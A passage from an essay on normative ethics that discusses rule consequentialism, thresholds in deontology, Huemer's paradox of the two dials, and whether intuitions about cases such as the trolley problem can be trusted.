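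The best code also includes a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the others. You may take my car without permission if that is the only way to reach a nuclear power station in time to prevent an accident. The rule doesn't allow you to take it just because doing so would be slightly better overall.

Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, discusses Leonard Kahn's example of a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. If we remove one Londoner at a time, it seems we must eventually reach a number too small to be a disaster. Richard Arneson asks why we should break the rules to prevent a disaster but not to prevent a near disaster.

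Woollard answers that what counts as a disaster depends on which rule we would have to break. Preventing one death is enough to justify breaking a promise but not cutting off someone's legs, and she thinks preventing a year's torture of a single Londoner justifies the lie. If John had to cut off Harriet's finger instead, the number of Londoners would matter, but she doubts the code would set an exact limit, because people would find it very hard to internalise a rule that treated *n* victims as completely different from *n* − 1. She therefore thinks this vagueness counts in favour of Hooker's theory.

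Her account is plausible, but it means each rule has its own threshold, and nobody has worked out which thresholds would have the best results. In practice, we decide that saving a life justifies breaking a promise as Ross did, by thinking about the case.

### Whether the principle does any work

Pluralists suspect that the same is true of the whole theory. Hooker's main argument for his principle is that it fits our considered judgements about promises, harm, families and so on, and gives them an impartial justification. He agrees that no theory could persuade us to give up our most secure convictions, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. So our confidence in the duties supports the principle, and pluralists may ask why we don't keep the duties without it.

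This charge goes too far. Newton's law of gravity also fitted orbits that astronomers already knew, and it still explained them. Hooker's principle also conflicts with Ross's view in some cases. Suppose you have promised to help a neighbour move a sofa, but you could instead take fifty children on a trip they would remember for years. Nothing disastrous will happen if they stay at school, and Hooker's rule about doing good applies only when we can do it without breaking promises. His code therefore seems to require you to move the sofa, while Ross could say that the trip does enough good to outweigh the promise.

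It is harder to tell whether the principle correctly explains our duties. Hooker agrees with Ross that one of Ross's two dying men should keep his promise to the other, but his reason is that people do better when nearly everyone accepts a rule about keeping promises. If the man breaks his promise, his companion will object because he promised, and that objection has nothing to do with how other people would fare under a different code.

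*Why One Basic Principle?*, an article in *Utilitas*, defends having a single principle on practical grounds, one of which is that it can guide us when we have no clear judgement about a case. Suppose a million people each pour a little waste into a river. No one person's waste makes anybody noticeably ill, so it isn't obvious that Ross's duty not to harm others applies. Hooker's test gives a clear answer, because it asks what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a rule that allowed the dumping.

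This is an advantage for anyone who has to write environmental laws or teach children, but it doesn't show that the principle is true. Hooker himself warns that the theory whose acceptance would have the best consequences may not be the correct one.

### Parfit's mountain

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists have been "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He started with the Kantian principle that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. He then argued, in outline, as follows.

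1. Everyone could rationally choose the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, because we all have strong impartial reasons to choose them, and nobody's personal reasons decisively outweigh these.
2. Everyone couldn't rationally choose any other principles, because somebody would have decisive reason to object to making things go worse.
3. So the Kantian principle tells us to follow the rule consequentialist's rules.
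4. If these are the only principles that everyone could rationally choose, nobody could reasonably reject them, so contractualists should follow them too.

Hooker describes an objection from Portmore, which develops one that David Lyons made in 1965. Suppose the best rules forbid wood fires, because smoke damages everyone's lungs. You would lose 10 units of well-being by giving up your fire, but your neighbours all still burn wood, and the air is so smoky that one fire makes no difference. Portmore thinks you have no sufficient reason to give it up, yet rule consequentialism seems to require it. This is especially awkward for Parfit, who later argued for rule consequentialism partly from cases like the river, where many small acts together do great harm.

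Parfit replied that the rules must have the best results at different levels of acceptance, and that one of them would forbid sacrifices that "would do no good whatever". That deals with the fire as described. But if giving it up would do half a unit of good, the rules need another clause about how much good makes a sacrifice worthwhile when few other people are making it. If we keep adding clauses, the theory gets closer to judging each act by its own results. If we stop because people can't learn any more clauses, the theory will still require some sacrifices that do almost no good.

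Parfit also had to revise the theories before they would agree, which makes their agreement less impressive. Scanlon's 1998 version of contractualism required us to help only Blue, while a rule consequentialist would surely choose rules that gave the other million people five more years each. The two theories agree only if contractualists let different people's reasons combine, as Parfit urged and Scanlon now accepts.

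Even if the theories agreed completely about which acts are wrong, they would still disagree about why. One set of rules could pass all three tests while only one of the tests, or none, explained why we should follow it.

### Definite or flexible

Any proposed master principle faces a dilemma. If it has definite implications, critics can look for cases where it goes wrong. If its defenders can adjust it to fit any verdict, cases can't refute it, but we learn nothing new from it.

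This dilemma doesn't prove that there is no master principle. A principle that a case could refute might still be true, in which case nobody will ever find a genuine counterexample. We therefore have to assess each proposal separately. Ideal utilitarians who count wrongdoing as bad can choose how bad it is, but they are committed to minimising it, and the case of Ada shows why that is a mistake. Consequentialisers avoid this problem by letting the ranking vary, but their principle then fits almost any verdict.

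Rule consequentialism comes closest to escaping the dilemma, because its verdicts depend on facts about trust, teaching and human nature that we could in principle discover without first deciding what is right. But this dependence also leaves it open to counterexamples. Suppose people were born with a horror of large facial birthmarks, and needed years of painful training to overcome it. A code that allowed them to shun the few people with such birthmarks might then have the highest expected value, because it would spare everyone else the training. Doubling the weight of the victims' well-being wouldn't change this if the training were painful enough. Hooker's theory would then imply that shunning them wasn't wrong, but it seems that it would be wrong, even if very hard to stop.

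Hooker could avoid this verdict by counting the shunning as bad in itself, but that is the kind of extra assumption he criticised in other theories. Parfit's combined theory would face the same case if the Kantian and contractualist tests select the same rules, and if they don't, the theories haven't converged.

Ross's account of lying is a small example of successful unification. It traces the duty not to lie to injury and broken promises, which also matter in other cases. It gives the right verdict about the card game Cheat and explains why the person lied to is the one with a complaint.

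A master principle would have to do this for all our duties. Rule consequentialism can give answers about new cases, as with the river, but it has trouble explaining whom we wrong. Scanlon's contractualism explains that better, because it bases right and wrong on what we could justify to each person, but it sometimes relies on moral judgements from outside the theory.

Our duties might also have a common source without there being a master principle. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, derives two moral principles from an account of what it is to be an agent. One resembles a deontological principle and the other a consequentialist one. On this view, neither comes from the other or from a higher moral principle, and we still have to weigh them when they conflict.

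## Weighing duties without a master principle

Someone who rejects every master principle still has to decide what to do when duties conflict. In 1931 the philosopher H. W. B. Joseph criticised views like Ross's, objecting that "our obligations are not a heap of unrelated obligations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Forty years later, Rawls wrote that a list of principles without an account of their weights is only "half a conception" of justice.

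Joseph asked what connects the duties, and Rawls asked how to choose between them. *Rossian Moral Pluralism* (Desaulniers, 2006) attributes both complaints to Hooker, who objects that pluralists have no founding principle to justify their duties and that their theory leaves too many conflicts unsettled.

### Is the list a heap?

In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, McNaughton answers Joseph by comparing Ross's list with Euclid's five axioms of geometry. No axiom follows from the others, but nobody calls geometry a heap, because together the axioms cover the whole subject. Ross's basic duties can also combine to support a single obligation. He thought, for example, that we should obey the law because we owe our country gratitude for what it has given us, because we implicitly promise to obey by living there, and because laws do good. People whose government terrorises them have little to be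 grateful for and get little good from its laws, so they have much less reason to obey.

The comparison is slightly too favourable to Ross, because Euclid's axioms don't conflict. As Ross pointed out, a triangle with two equal sides must have two equal angles, whatever else is true of it, but an act that keeps a promise may still be wrong because of something else about it. So McNaughton has a good answer to Joseph, but Rawls's complaint remains unanswered.

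Finding a single idea behind all the duties might not help with that complaint either. Allegri (2022), in *Conflicting Values and Moral Pluralism in Normative Ethics*, considers the suggestion that keeping promises, telling the truth and so on are all ways of respecting people. He points out that both sides in the euthanasia debate appeal to respect for human dignity. If two conflicting acts both show respect, we still have to choose between them.

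### Known duties and uncertain verdicts

Ross accepted much of what Rawls would later say, since he thought we have only "more or less probable opinions" about what to do when duties conflict. One reason is that every act eventually affects many people in ways we can't foresee. But even if we knew all the effects, we would have no principle for combining the considerations on each side. Ross compared this to judging the overall beauty of a poem that is beautiful in some ways but not others, which nobody does by calculation.

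He admitted that we therefore need some luck to do the right thing. But careful thought improves our chances, just as people who think about their own interests generally do better than people who act on a whim.

Ross exaggerated how much surer we are of moral principles than of what to do in particular cases. Suppose you have promised to meet a student, and on the way you see a child drowning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, you can be as certain that you should save the child as you are that promises carry moral weight. Ross also wavered about whether justice is a separate duty, so he wasn't always certain about the principles.

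Rawls allowed that pluralism might be true. He illustrated the problem of weighing principles with two of them, one favouring more total well-being and the other favouring equality. Suppose you think a society with a total of 100, shared equally, is as just as a somewhat unequal one with a total of 130. We could plot all the combinations you find equally just and join them in a curve, which would let us predict your judgements. But the curve wouldn't justify them, and someone who cares less about equality would draw a different one. If neither of you can explain your weights, Rawls thought, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end."

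That seems too pessimistic, because people who weigh duties differently can still compare cases. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that we can start with clear verdicts and work backwards to the weights. Suppose you should keep a certain promise when breaking it would do 50 more units of good, but break it when that would do 300 more. Its weight is then between 50 and 300. If similar comparisons show that repairing some damage you caused has a weight between 400 and 600, you should repair the damage when you can't do both. If that seems wrong, you have reason to reconsider at least one of the earlier judgements, and so does anyone who shares them.

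This inference assumes that the duties weigh the same when they conflict as they did before. Tucker doesn't think weights are always constant. He distinguishes a reason's default weight from its weight in a particular situation, so a promise may normally weigh a lot but count for nothing if someone forced you to make it. In another of his examples, helping Bert alone or Ernie alone has a weight of 10, but helping both has a weight of only 18. We can still add the weights if, say, each benefit weighs 9 when we help both.

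But if we can adjust the weights whenever they give the wrong answer, they will fit any verdict, which was also the problem with consequentialising. Tucker requires an explanation for every departure from the default. This restricts the weights only if the explanation also applies to other cases, as it does when we say that threats void promises.

### Extremism or arbitrariness

Rawls tried to reduce the need for weighing by ranking his principles, so that basic rights always come before a fair distribution of wealth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Ross could reply that a massive benefit to the worst off might justify a trivial violation of someone's rights.

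Anyone who believes in constraints faces a dilemma. A constraint that never gives way seems extreme, but one that sometimes gives way must have a threshold at which it does so, and it is hard to justify putting the threshold in any particular place. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander as thinking that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary".

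Pluralists don't need a threshold to explain why Ada may not kill Colin to save one other person. McNaughton points out that the benefit to one is roughly equal to the loss to the other, so any independent duty not to harm people is enough to make the killing wrong. When more lives are at stake, he is prepared to accept something close to the extreme view. He thinks it may never be right to kill an innocent child, even though the good that would result always counts in favour of doing so. Few people would still agree if killing one child would save a million others.

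Suppose instead that Ada may kill Colin to save 1,000 or more people, but must let 999 die rather than kill him. This rule could mean that the constraint disappears at the threshold, leaving Ada to count lives as a utilitarian would. Or it could mean that killing Colin always counts as heavily as 1,000 deaths, however many people are in danger. The table shows how strong the case for killing him would then be.

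| People saved | If the constraint disappears | If the constraint keeps its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | Forbidden | 999 − 1,000 = −1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 − 1 = 999 | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 − 1 = 1,000 | 1,001 − 1,000 = 1 |

If the constraint disappears, one extra life turns a strict prohibition into an overwhelming case for killing Colin, which is hard to believe. The change is much less strange if the constraint keeps its weight, because the two sides were already almost equal and one more life is enough to change the verdict. Utilitarians also think a single life can do this, for instance when one rock has a second swimmer on it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a similar view about which beings count morally, on which crossing the threshold makes a moderate rather than a radical difference.

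This doesn't explain why the threshold should be 1,000 and not 900. Most people wouldn't let Ada kill Colin to save five people but would let her do it to save a million. Such judgements narrow the range, but they don't pick out one number. Utilitarians don't have this problem, because they think Colin's death counts exactly as much as anyone else's.

Pluralists can reply that some quantities may have no deeper explanation. Physicists can't derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, so they measure it. But their measurements nearly agree, whereas one thoughtful person might put Ada's threshold at 50 and another at 50,000.

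Thresholds can also have odd effects. Suppose 999 people are in danger, and a brave man joins them so that Ada will be allowed to kill Colin. It is hard to believe that he can make the killing permissible just by walking into the danger. A pluralist could refuse to count people who put themselves at risk for this purpose. That seems sensible, but it is another rule that needs a justification.

### Mary's two dials

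*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009) describes a problem for the view that it is wrong to harm people in certain ways just to produce a somewhat greater benefit for others. Huemer calls this view "weak deontology". The problem arises wherever we put the threshold for how large the benefit must be to justify the harm. Let's say it must be at least three times the harm.

Mary works in a prison where guards are unjustly torturing two prisoners, A and B, with electric currents. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The numbers show how much better or worse off each prisoner would be.

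| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Left dial | −1 | +2 |
| Right dial | +2 | −1 |
| Both dials | +1 | +1 |

Turning the left dial hurts prisoner A in order to give prisoner B only twice as much benefit, so it is wrong. Turning the right dial is wrong for the same reason, with the prisoners' roles reversed, whether or not Mary has already turned the left one. Yet if she turns both, each prisoner suffers less than if she turns neither. Surely she may turn both, and perhaps she must.

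The trouble arises because the verdict depends on whether we count turning both dials as one act or two. If we multiply each harm by three, each dial scores 2 − 3 = −1, for a total of −2. But if we treat turning both dials as one act, it harms nobody and scores +2.

Huemer thinks it can't depend on that. He compares the case with Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who believed that heavier objects fall faster. Suppose we tie a musket ball to a cannonball. If they count as one heavier object, they should fall faster than the cannonball alone, but if they are still two objects, the musket ball should slow the cannonball down. But how fast they fall can't depend on whether we count them as one object or two.

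He also relies on the principle that if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both. The words "given that" are important. If a bomb will explode unless you cut the red and blue wires together, it would be wrong to cut only one. But given that you are cutting the red wire, you should cut the blue one too, so the principle doesn't forbid cutting both.

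A defender of constraints might say that turning the right dial doesn't really harm B, since he ends up in less pain than before. Huemer answers with the case of Jane, a sadist who finds a prisoner attached to a faulty torture machine whose current is gradually falling. She turns the current up a little. The prisoner's pain still falls, though more slowly, but she is plainly hurting him.

Another reply is that A and B would agree to let Mary turn both dials. But each might be so angry about the torture that he would agree only to her turning the dial that helps him, even though he would rather she turned both than neither. If she needed their consent, she would have to leave them both in more pain than if she turned both dials.

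A better reply is that Mary doesn't have to justify each turn separately, because both belong to a plan that leaves each man better off. If A complains about the left dial, she can say that he will suffer less than if she had never touched the controls. On this view, turning the right dial isn't wrong once she has turned the left one as part of the plan, so we can keep Huemer's principle about doing two wrong things.

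Huemer thinks it is ad hoc to allow harmful acts because they belong to a set that benefits everyone. He imagines that Mary turns only the left dial and then leaves her job. Ten years later, she finds the same two men in another prison and turns only the right dial. People who believe in constraints would say that both acts were wrong, and he can't see why shortening the gap to one second should matter. In another version, someone has already turned the left dial, and Mary can't remember whether it was her or another guard. It seems absurd that she would have to find out who turned it before touching the right one.

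The appeal to a plan deals with both cases. Mary had no plan to help both men when she turned the dials ten years apart, and the same could be true if she turned them a second apart. If she can't remember who turned the left dial, she isn't carrying out a plan now, so she doesn't need to find out. But if she turned the left dial as part of her plan and then forgot, she would have to leave A in more pain than when she arrived, which is an unpleasant consequence.

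Huemer thinks utilitarianism is the only natural solution, because it permits Mary to turn either dial. But it also permits the surgeon to kill her healthy patient, and he admits that he can't make this much easier to accept. According to *The biggest problem with deontology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he nevertheless favours weak deontology. The post gives a version of the dial case in which you take $1 from one person's bank account to give another $2, and then do the reverse. Both end up $1 richer, and their only possible complaint is that you had no right to touch their accounts.

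The paradox is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies harms by a fixed number and judges each act separately. Ross never proposed a rule like that, but he would still have to say when we should judge two acts together, and his theory gives no way to decide this.

### When neither duty seems stronger

Suppose you have promised to help your brother move house on Saturday, but Saturday is also the only day you can mend an elderly neighbour's fence that you broke last week. After careful thought, neither duty seems stronger to you. Ross could say that one is stronger and you don't know which.

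Another explanation is that "stronger" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and there may likewise be no fact about which of your duties is stronger. Vagueness could also explain why we can't find the exact number of lives that would permit Ada to kill Colin. But it doesn't explain why the unclear cases begin at, say, a few hundred lives rather than twenty. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* also rejects the reply that thresholds are merely vague.

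Ruth Chang has a different explanation, which starts from small improvements, like the extra £100 a year that doesn't settle the choice between law and music. Suppose your brother has one more box than you thought. This makes the promise slightly stronger, but it still doesn't seem stronger than the duty to mend the fence, so the two duties can't have been equally strong.

Someone who attributes hard cases to ignorance will say that mending the fence was slightly more important all along. Chang replies with cases in which we don't seem to be missing any information. If you have just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, you may judge that neither tastes better, and a slightly more fragrant tea might not taste better than the coffee either. This reply is convincing for drinks but less so for duties, because we nearly always lack some relevant facts, such as how much your neighbour minds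 about the fence.

We can easily compare a promise with a duty to help when one is much more serious, as in the case of the road accident. Chang therefore says that, if the argument works, the two duties are on a par rather than incomparable. On this view you may do either, and pluralists can be certain about the accident without having an answer about the fence.

Parity has a difficulty of its own. Suppose an aid worker can send a nurse with two boxes of medicine to the hills or to the coast, where people have different needs, and the options are on a par. She chooses the hills, then switches to the coast. The next day she switches back, but by then one of the boxes has spoiled. She never chose an option worse than the alternative, yet the nurse goes to the hills with one box when she could have taken two. Like Mary, the aid worker has to consider her decisions together.

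### Balancing and specifying

Doctors often face conflicts between duties. The American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for dealing with them: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. None of the four always takes priority, so doctors have to balance them.

Suppose Dan has an inherited heart condition that can kill without warning. His sister Eve has a 50% chance of having it too, and a simple treatment would protect her. Dan refuses to let his doctor tell her.

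Beauchamp and Childress require more of the doctor than a judgment about which principle seems weightier. She may override one only if she has a good reason, a realistic chance of success and no better alternative, and she must infringe it as little as possible. So she should first try to persuade Dan. If that fails, she might advise Eve to have her heart checked without saying why. These conditions don't tell her how to weigh privacy against a life, but she may no longer need to know, because this advice protects Eve while revealing very little about Dan.

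In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that balancing leaves too much to intuition. He proposed that we specify our duties by adding details about when and how they apply until they no longer conflict. For example, "keep your patients' secrets" could become "keep your patients' secrets unless a relative is in grave and preventable danger and the patient refuses to warn them". Richardson thought we should choose the specification that makes all our norms fit together best.

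The rule "keep your patients' secrets even if a relative is in danger" would also remove the conflict, and choosing between the two rules seems to require the weighing that Richardson wanted to avoid. Other rules can help, since an exception for Eve fits well with a rule that lets doctors warn people about infectious diseases. But if someone objects to that rule as well, we have to compare privacy with safety again. The main advantage of specification is that the doctor has to state her exception and then apply it to her next patient, which makes it harder for her to favour the people she likes.

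Robert Veatch, another bioethicist, combines ranking with balancing. As Allegri explains, he gives duties such as keeping promises and respecting people's choices absolute priority over doing good, and balances duties only when they have the same rank. This seems to mean that you must keep an appointment to play tennis rather than rescue someone from a burning building. Veatch replies that justice also requires the rescue, because the person in the fire is much worse off than your tennis partner, and justice can outweigh a promise.

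But suppose your partner is poor and lonely, and by missing the game you could save three hundred rich wedding guests from a night of food poisoning. Even while sick, the guests would be better off than your partner, so justice gives you no reason to help them. Veatch's ranking then requires you to play tennis, which seems wrong.

Allegri thinks that some indeterminacy is unavoidable, and that we should welcome it because a moral theory shouldn't be a handbook that people apply mechanically. He is probably right that we can't avoid it, but it is less clear that we should welcome it, because Eve could die if her doctor has to rely on judgement and judges badly.

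### Do monists avoid weighing?

Most monists have to weigh things too. As Ross and Rawls noted, Moore had to rely on intuition to compare one kind of good with another. Changing the theory to avoid counterexamples usually requires more weighing. A utilitarian who gives extra weight to the worst off has to decide how much, and one who counts broken promises as bad in themselves has to decide how bad. Hooker's rule consequentialists have to decide when a disaster is serious enough to justify breaking a rule.

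Vagueness and parity can arise between goods as well as between duties. Choosing between a year of study and a year with friends may be no easier than choosing between your brother and the fence, and adding one more book to the year of study wouldn't settle it.

Classical utilitarians avoid some of this difficulty by saying that only pleasure is good and that it comes in amounts we can add up. In practice, they still have to compare an hour of agony with a month of boredom, and my headache with yours. They can say there is a correct answer even if we can't find it, but Ross could say the same about weighing duties.

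Utilitarians do have the advantage of being able to say what would make an answer correct: one option contains more pleasure. Ross can say only that one duty is weightier than another, and that careful reflection is our best guide to which. But utilitarians have this advantage only if they keep to the simplest form of their theory, which implies that the father should leave his feverish daughter and the doctors should amputate Margaret's foot. Being able to settle conflicts also isn't much evidence that a principle is true, since "Always do what your eldest living relative wants" would settle most of them.

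## How much weight judgements about cases deserve

We reject the principle that we should always do what our eldest living relative wants, because some of these relatives would want terrible things. In doing so, we test the principle by judgements about cases, as critics of utilitarianism do with the surgeon and the feverish child. Utilitarians can reply that the judgements are mistaken and their principle is correct. So we need to know when a judgement about a case is enough reason to reject a principle.

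### Ross's data and Smart's doubts

Ross used moral convictions as data, much as scientists use observations, but he knew that the comparison wasn't exact. Physicists can check their opinions by observation, but he thought we can get at the facts about right and wrong only by thinking about them. When utilitarians told him that promises have no force of their own, he couldn't believe it, "in spite of a very genuine attempt".

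Ross didn't trust all his convictions equally. He thought he knew that promises bind us, but regarded many of his views about particular institutions as fallible opinions, based on an imperfect study of their effects. He was less careful about whose convictions should count. He relied on those of "the best people", which he thought reflected the moral experience of many generations. But for many generations, respected people approved of slavery. If we say that they weren't the best people, we need a way to identify the best people that doesn't depend on whether they agree with us.

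Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams, was inclined to test his feelings about cases by the utilitarian principle, rather than the other way round. He thought those feelings might come from our moral conditioning in childhood. He also rejected the comparison between feelings about cases and scientific observations. Observations are usually more secure than the theories they test, but he asked why our feelings about particular cases should deserve more notice than our general feelings.

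Smart admitted that our approval of the utilitarian principle might come from conditioning too, and the sheriff case gave him some sympathy for the opposite method, which tests principles against our judgements about cases. He concluded that perhaps no possible ethical theory fits all our attitudes, because those attitudes conflict. We have all had many kinds of moral conditioning, which may well be incompatible.

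That may be true, but the sheriff case is weak evidence for it. Someone who is horrified both at framing an innocent man and at letting hundreds of people die hasn't contradicted himself. Ross would expect both reactions, since he thought both considerations count. It would be a problem if people changed their minds about whether the sheriff should frame the man when only their mood had changed.

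Some moral judgements do change for reasons like this. Nye (2015), in *Directly Plausible Principles*, describes several experiments. In one, people were more likely to choose a policy for 600 people when told that it would save 200 than when told that 400 would die. In another, people's opinions about the loop version of the trolley case depended on which similar cases they had considered first. Bad smells and dirty desks have also led people to judge others more harshly.

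We should therefore describe a case in more than one way and reconsider it later, before relying on our verdict. But these experiments don't show that every verdict is unreliable, just as optical illusions don't show that we can never trust our eyes.

### Confidence in verdicts and principles

If a principle implies that a verdict is false, they can't both be true, so our confidence in the two shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Someone who is 90% sure that the surgeon may not operate should be at most 10% sure of act utilitarianism. The limit also applies in reverse, so someone who is 80% sure of act utilitarianism should be at most 20% sure that the operation is wrong. A single conflict therefore doesn't show whether to give up the principle or the verdict.

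Several conflicts together can damage the principle much more than one. Suppose you are 70% sure of each of three verdicts: that the surgeon may not operate, that you should keep your promise to A, and that the government should give Ann and Ben 10 each. Act utilitarianism can be true only if all three verdicts are false. If the errors were independent, the probability that all three are false would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if all three verdicts came from the same unreliable source, they might all be true or all be false. Act utilitarianism could then have a probability of up to 30%.

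The number of counterexamples matters less than whether our verdicts about them could all be wrong for the same reason. Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have tried to find such a reason.

### The argument from irrelevant features

*Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) starts with research on how people make moral judgements. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They mentioned dangers such as inbreeding, then remembered that the story ruled these out, and many eventually said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded that people usually judge first and find reasons afterwards.

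Greene scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas, including two versions of the trolley case. Most people accept diverting the trolley to save five people but reject saving them by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Greene found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when the harm was "personal", like the push.

Singer's explanation is that our ancestors, who lived in small groups and could kill only at close range, such as by hitting or strangling, evolved strong emotional reactions to that kind of violence. Nobody could kill a person by diverting a trolley until the last century or two, so we have no such reaction to throwing a switch. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing someone was possible a million years ago.

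Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out what he takes to be Singer and Greene's best argument. He calls verdicts like the one against pushing the stranger "deontological". In outline, the argument is:

1. The emotional processes that produce deontological verdicts respond to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So these processes respond to something morally irrelevant.
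4. So deontological verdicts, unlike utilitarian ones, deserve no weight.

### What the brain scans add

Berker's main objection is that the brain scans add no support to this argument. The second premise is a moral judgement, and no scan could establish it. If we accept it, we can delete the word "emotional" from the first premise without weakening the argument. We should discount a verdict that depends on something irrelevant, whichever part of the brain produced it. If the verdict depends on something relevant, we would need a further reason to distrust it because emotion was involved, and many philosophers think that emotions help us notice what matters.

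The first premise is also doubtful. Frances Kamm describes a case in which a trolley is heading for five people sitting on a giant revolving tray. You can push the tray to swing them out of the way, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, even though you would be killing him by your own physical effort. If others agree, those who object to pushing the stranger off the footbridge must be responding to something more specific than personal violence. We would have to know what that is before we could call it irrelevant.

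Part of the original evidence has also turned out to be wrong. Greene and his colleagues had reported that people who approved of personal harms took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. But their dilemmas included one about an architect who considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly rejects this, which lowered the average time for disapproving answers. Without cases like that one, there was no reliable difference.

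Even if the argument succeeded, it would cover only some of the counterexamples to utilitarianism. As Berker points out, deontologists also object to lying and breaking promises. Nobody uses violence in Ross's promise case, or when a government chooses how much Ann and Ben will have. So a reaction against close-range killing can't explain all three verdicts we considered together.

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues more generally that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, describes Greene as claiming that we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar. This claim doesn't require us to decide first whether personal harm matters, so it avoids Berker's main objection.

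But it isn't clear which problems are unfamiliar, and Dale criticises Greene's use of unfamiliarity. Few people have had to divert a trolley, but most have made promises and looked after someone who was ill. Greene could say that even these cases become unfamiliar when we stipulate exactly how much good each act will do. If so, our verdicts about the feverish child would be less trustworthy than they seem, although most of what we know about the case comes from ordinary life.

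Greene's argument also requires both halves of his theory to be true. Guy Kahane's *On the Wrong Track* (2012) separates the claim that automatic processes produce deontological judgements from the claim that conscious reasoning produces utilitarian ones. Evidence for the first needn't support the second, because all moral judgements might be automatic.

### Debunking both sides

Singer could appeal to evolution more broadly. He points out that genes leading us to care for our relatives are likely to spread, which helps explain why we think we owe more to our own children. Monkeys groom each other, and may attack those who don't return the favour. He thinks ideas of fairness, gratitude and punishment could have developed from behaviour like this. That would account for many of the duties on Ross's list.

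But Berker thinks that the intuitions that support utilitarianism are also products of evolution, directly or indirectly, as is our ability to do mathematics. Singer replies that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one is different, because natural selection gave us no general love of strangers. He suggests that this judgement may be a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

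Nye doesn't think this distinction helps. If we distrust a moral belief because we would have evolved to hold it whether or not it was true, we should also distrust beliefs that are accidental by-products of evolution, since we can explain those without assuming they are true. The same goes for beliefs that come from our culture. An argument this broad would discredit every moral belief, including Singer's.

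Some evolved beliefs also seem sound. For example, our belief that we have reason not to hit ourselves with hammers probably helped our ancestors survive. Nye sees no need to give it up, because it follows from the very plausible principle that we have reason to avoid what causes us pain. Classical utilitarians would find it hard to disagree, since their theory holds that pain is bad.

Singer's judgement about the five deaths also doesn't establish utilitarianism. Ross could agree that five deaths are worse than one and still think that the surgeon must not kill her patient. To conclude that we should push the stranger off the footbridge, Singer adds the premise that the two trolley cases have no morally relevant differences, which his opponents deny.

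Singer has also relied on a verdict about a case. Elizabeth Harman's *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out that his argument about famine uses the judgement that we should save a drowning child to support a general principle about preventing harm. Our reaction to a child in front of us may well have an evolutionary explanation. Singer could say that the principle is plausible without the case, but then he would lose what makes his argument so persuasive.

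### Testing principles directly

Nye thinks evolutionary explanations give us a reason to look for principles that support our verdicts about cases, and that we should ultimately judge by those principles. He thinks cases can suggest a principle or help us understand what it means, but that we should never reject a principle just because it conflicts with our verdict about a case.

His best example is a slaveholder whose judgements consistently depend on race. Considering more cases may not help him, because he will bring the same prejudice to each of them. But if we ask him directly whether skin colour and ancestry could matter in themselves, he may realise that they couldn't, once he sees that race amounts to nothing more. That general principle would then correct his judgements about cases.

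This is a good reason not to treat verdicts about cases as final. But Ross already let convictions correct one another, and the conviction that skin colour doesn't matter in itself could correct the slaveholder's verdicts. Rawls called the process of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together reflective equilibrium. Singer objects that if this process allows us to reject every ordinary moral belief, it is almost empty as a method. But a jury is free to convict or acquit, and the evidence is still relevant to its decision.

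Testing principles directly doesn't clearly favour utilitarianism either. Ross found the general principle that promises create obligations self-evident, but not the principle that only producing good can make an act obligatory. Nye himself believes that Sidgwick and Ross both started from principles that seemed plausible on their own, yet Sidgwick became a utilitarian and Ross a pluralist.

It is also hard to keep cases from influencing how plausible a principle seems. "We should always do the most good" sounds right until we learn that it requires the surgeon to operate. Nye could say that the case has only helped us understand the principle. But if the principle seems less plausible afterwards because we think the operation would be wrong, we are using that judgement as evidence against the principle.

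### Verdicts around the world

Philosophers often write that "most people" agree about a case after asking only their colleagues and students. Psychologists have asked many more people about the trolley cases. According to *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021), about four-fifths of the people in earlier studies approved of diverting the trolley, while about half approved of pushing the man off the bridge.

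For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 70,000 responses in ten languages to three cases: diverting the trolley, the loop version and the footbridge. People in every country ranked the cases in the same order, but their willingness to accept the sacrifice varied between countries. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) notes that acceptance was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

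A later study by Bago and colleagues supports the main finding. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports that in all 45 countries they studied, people were more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man. It also describes a smaller comparison in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua preferred utilitarian answers less strongly than Canadians did. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of utilitarian answers among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so remote communities don't all respond alike.

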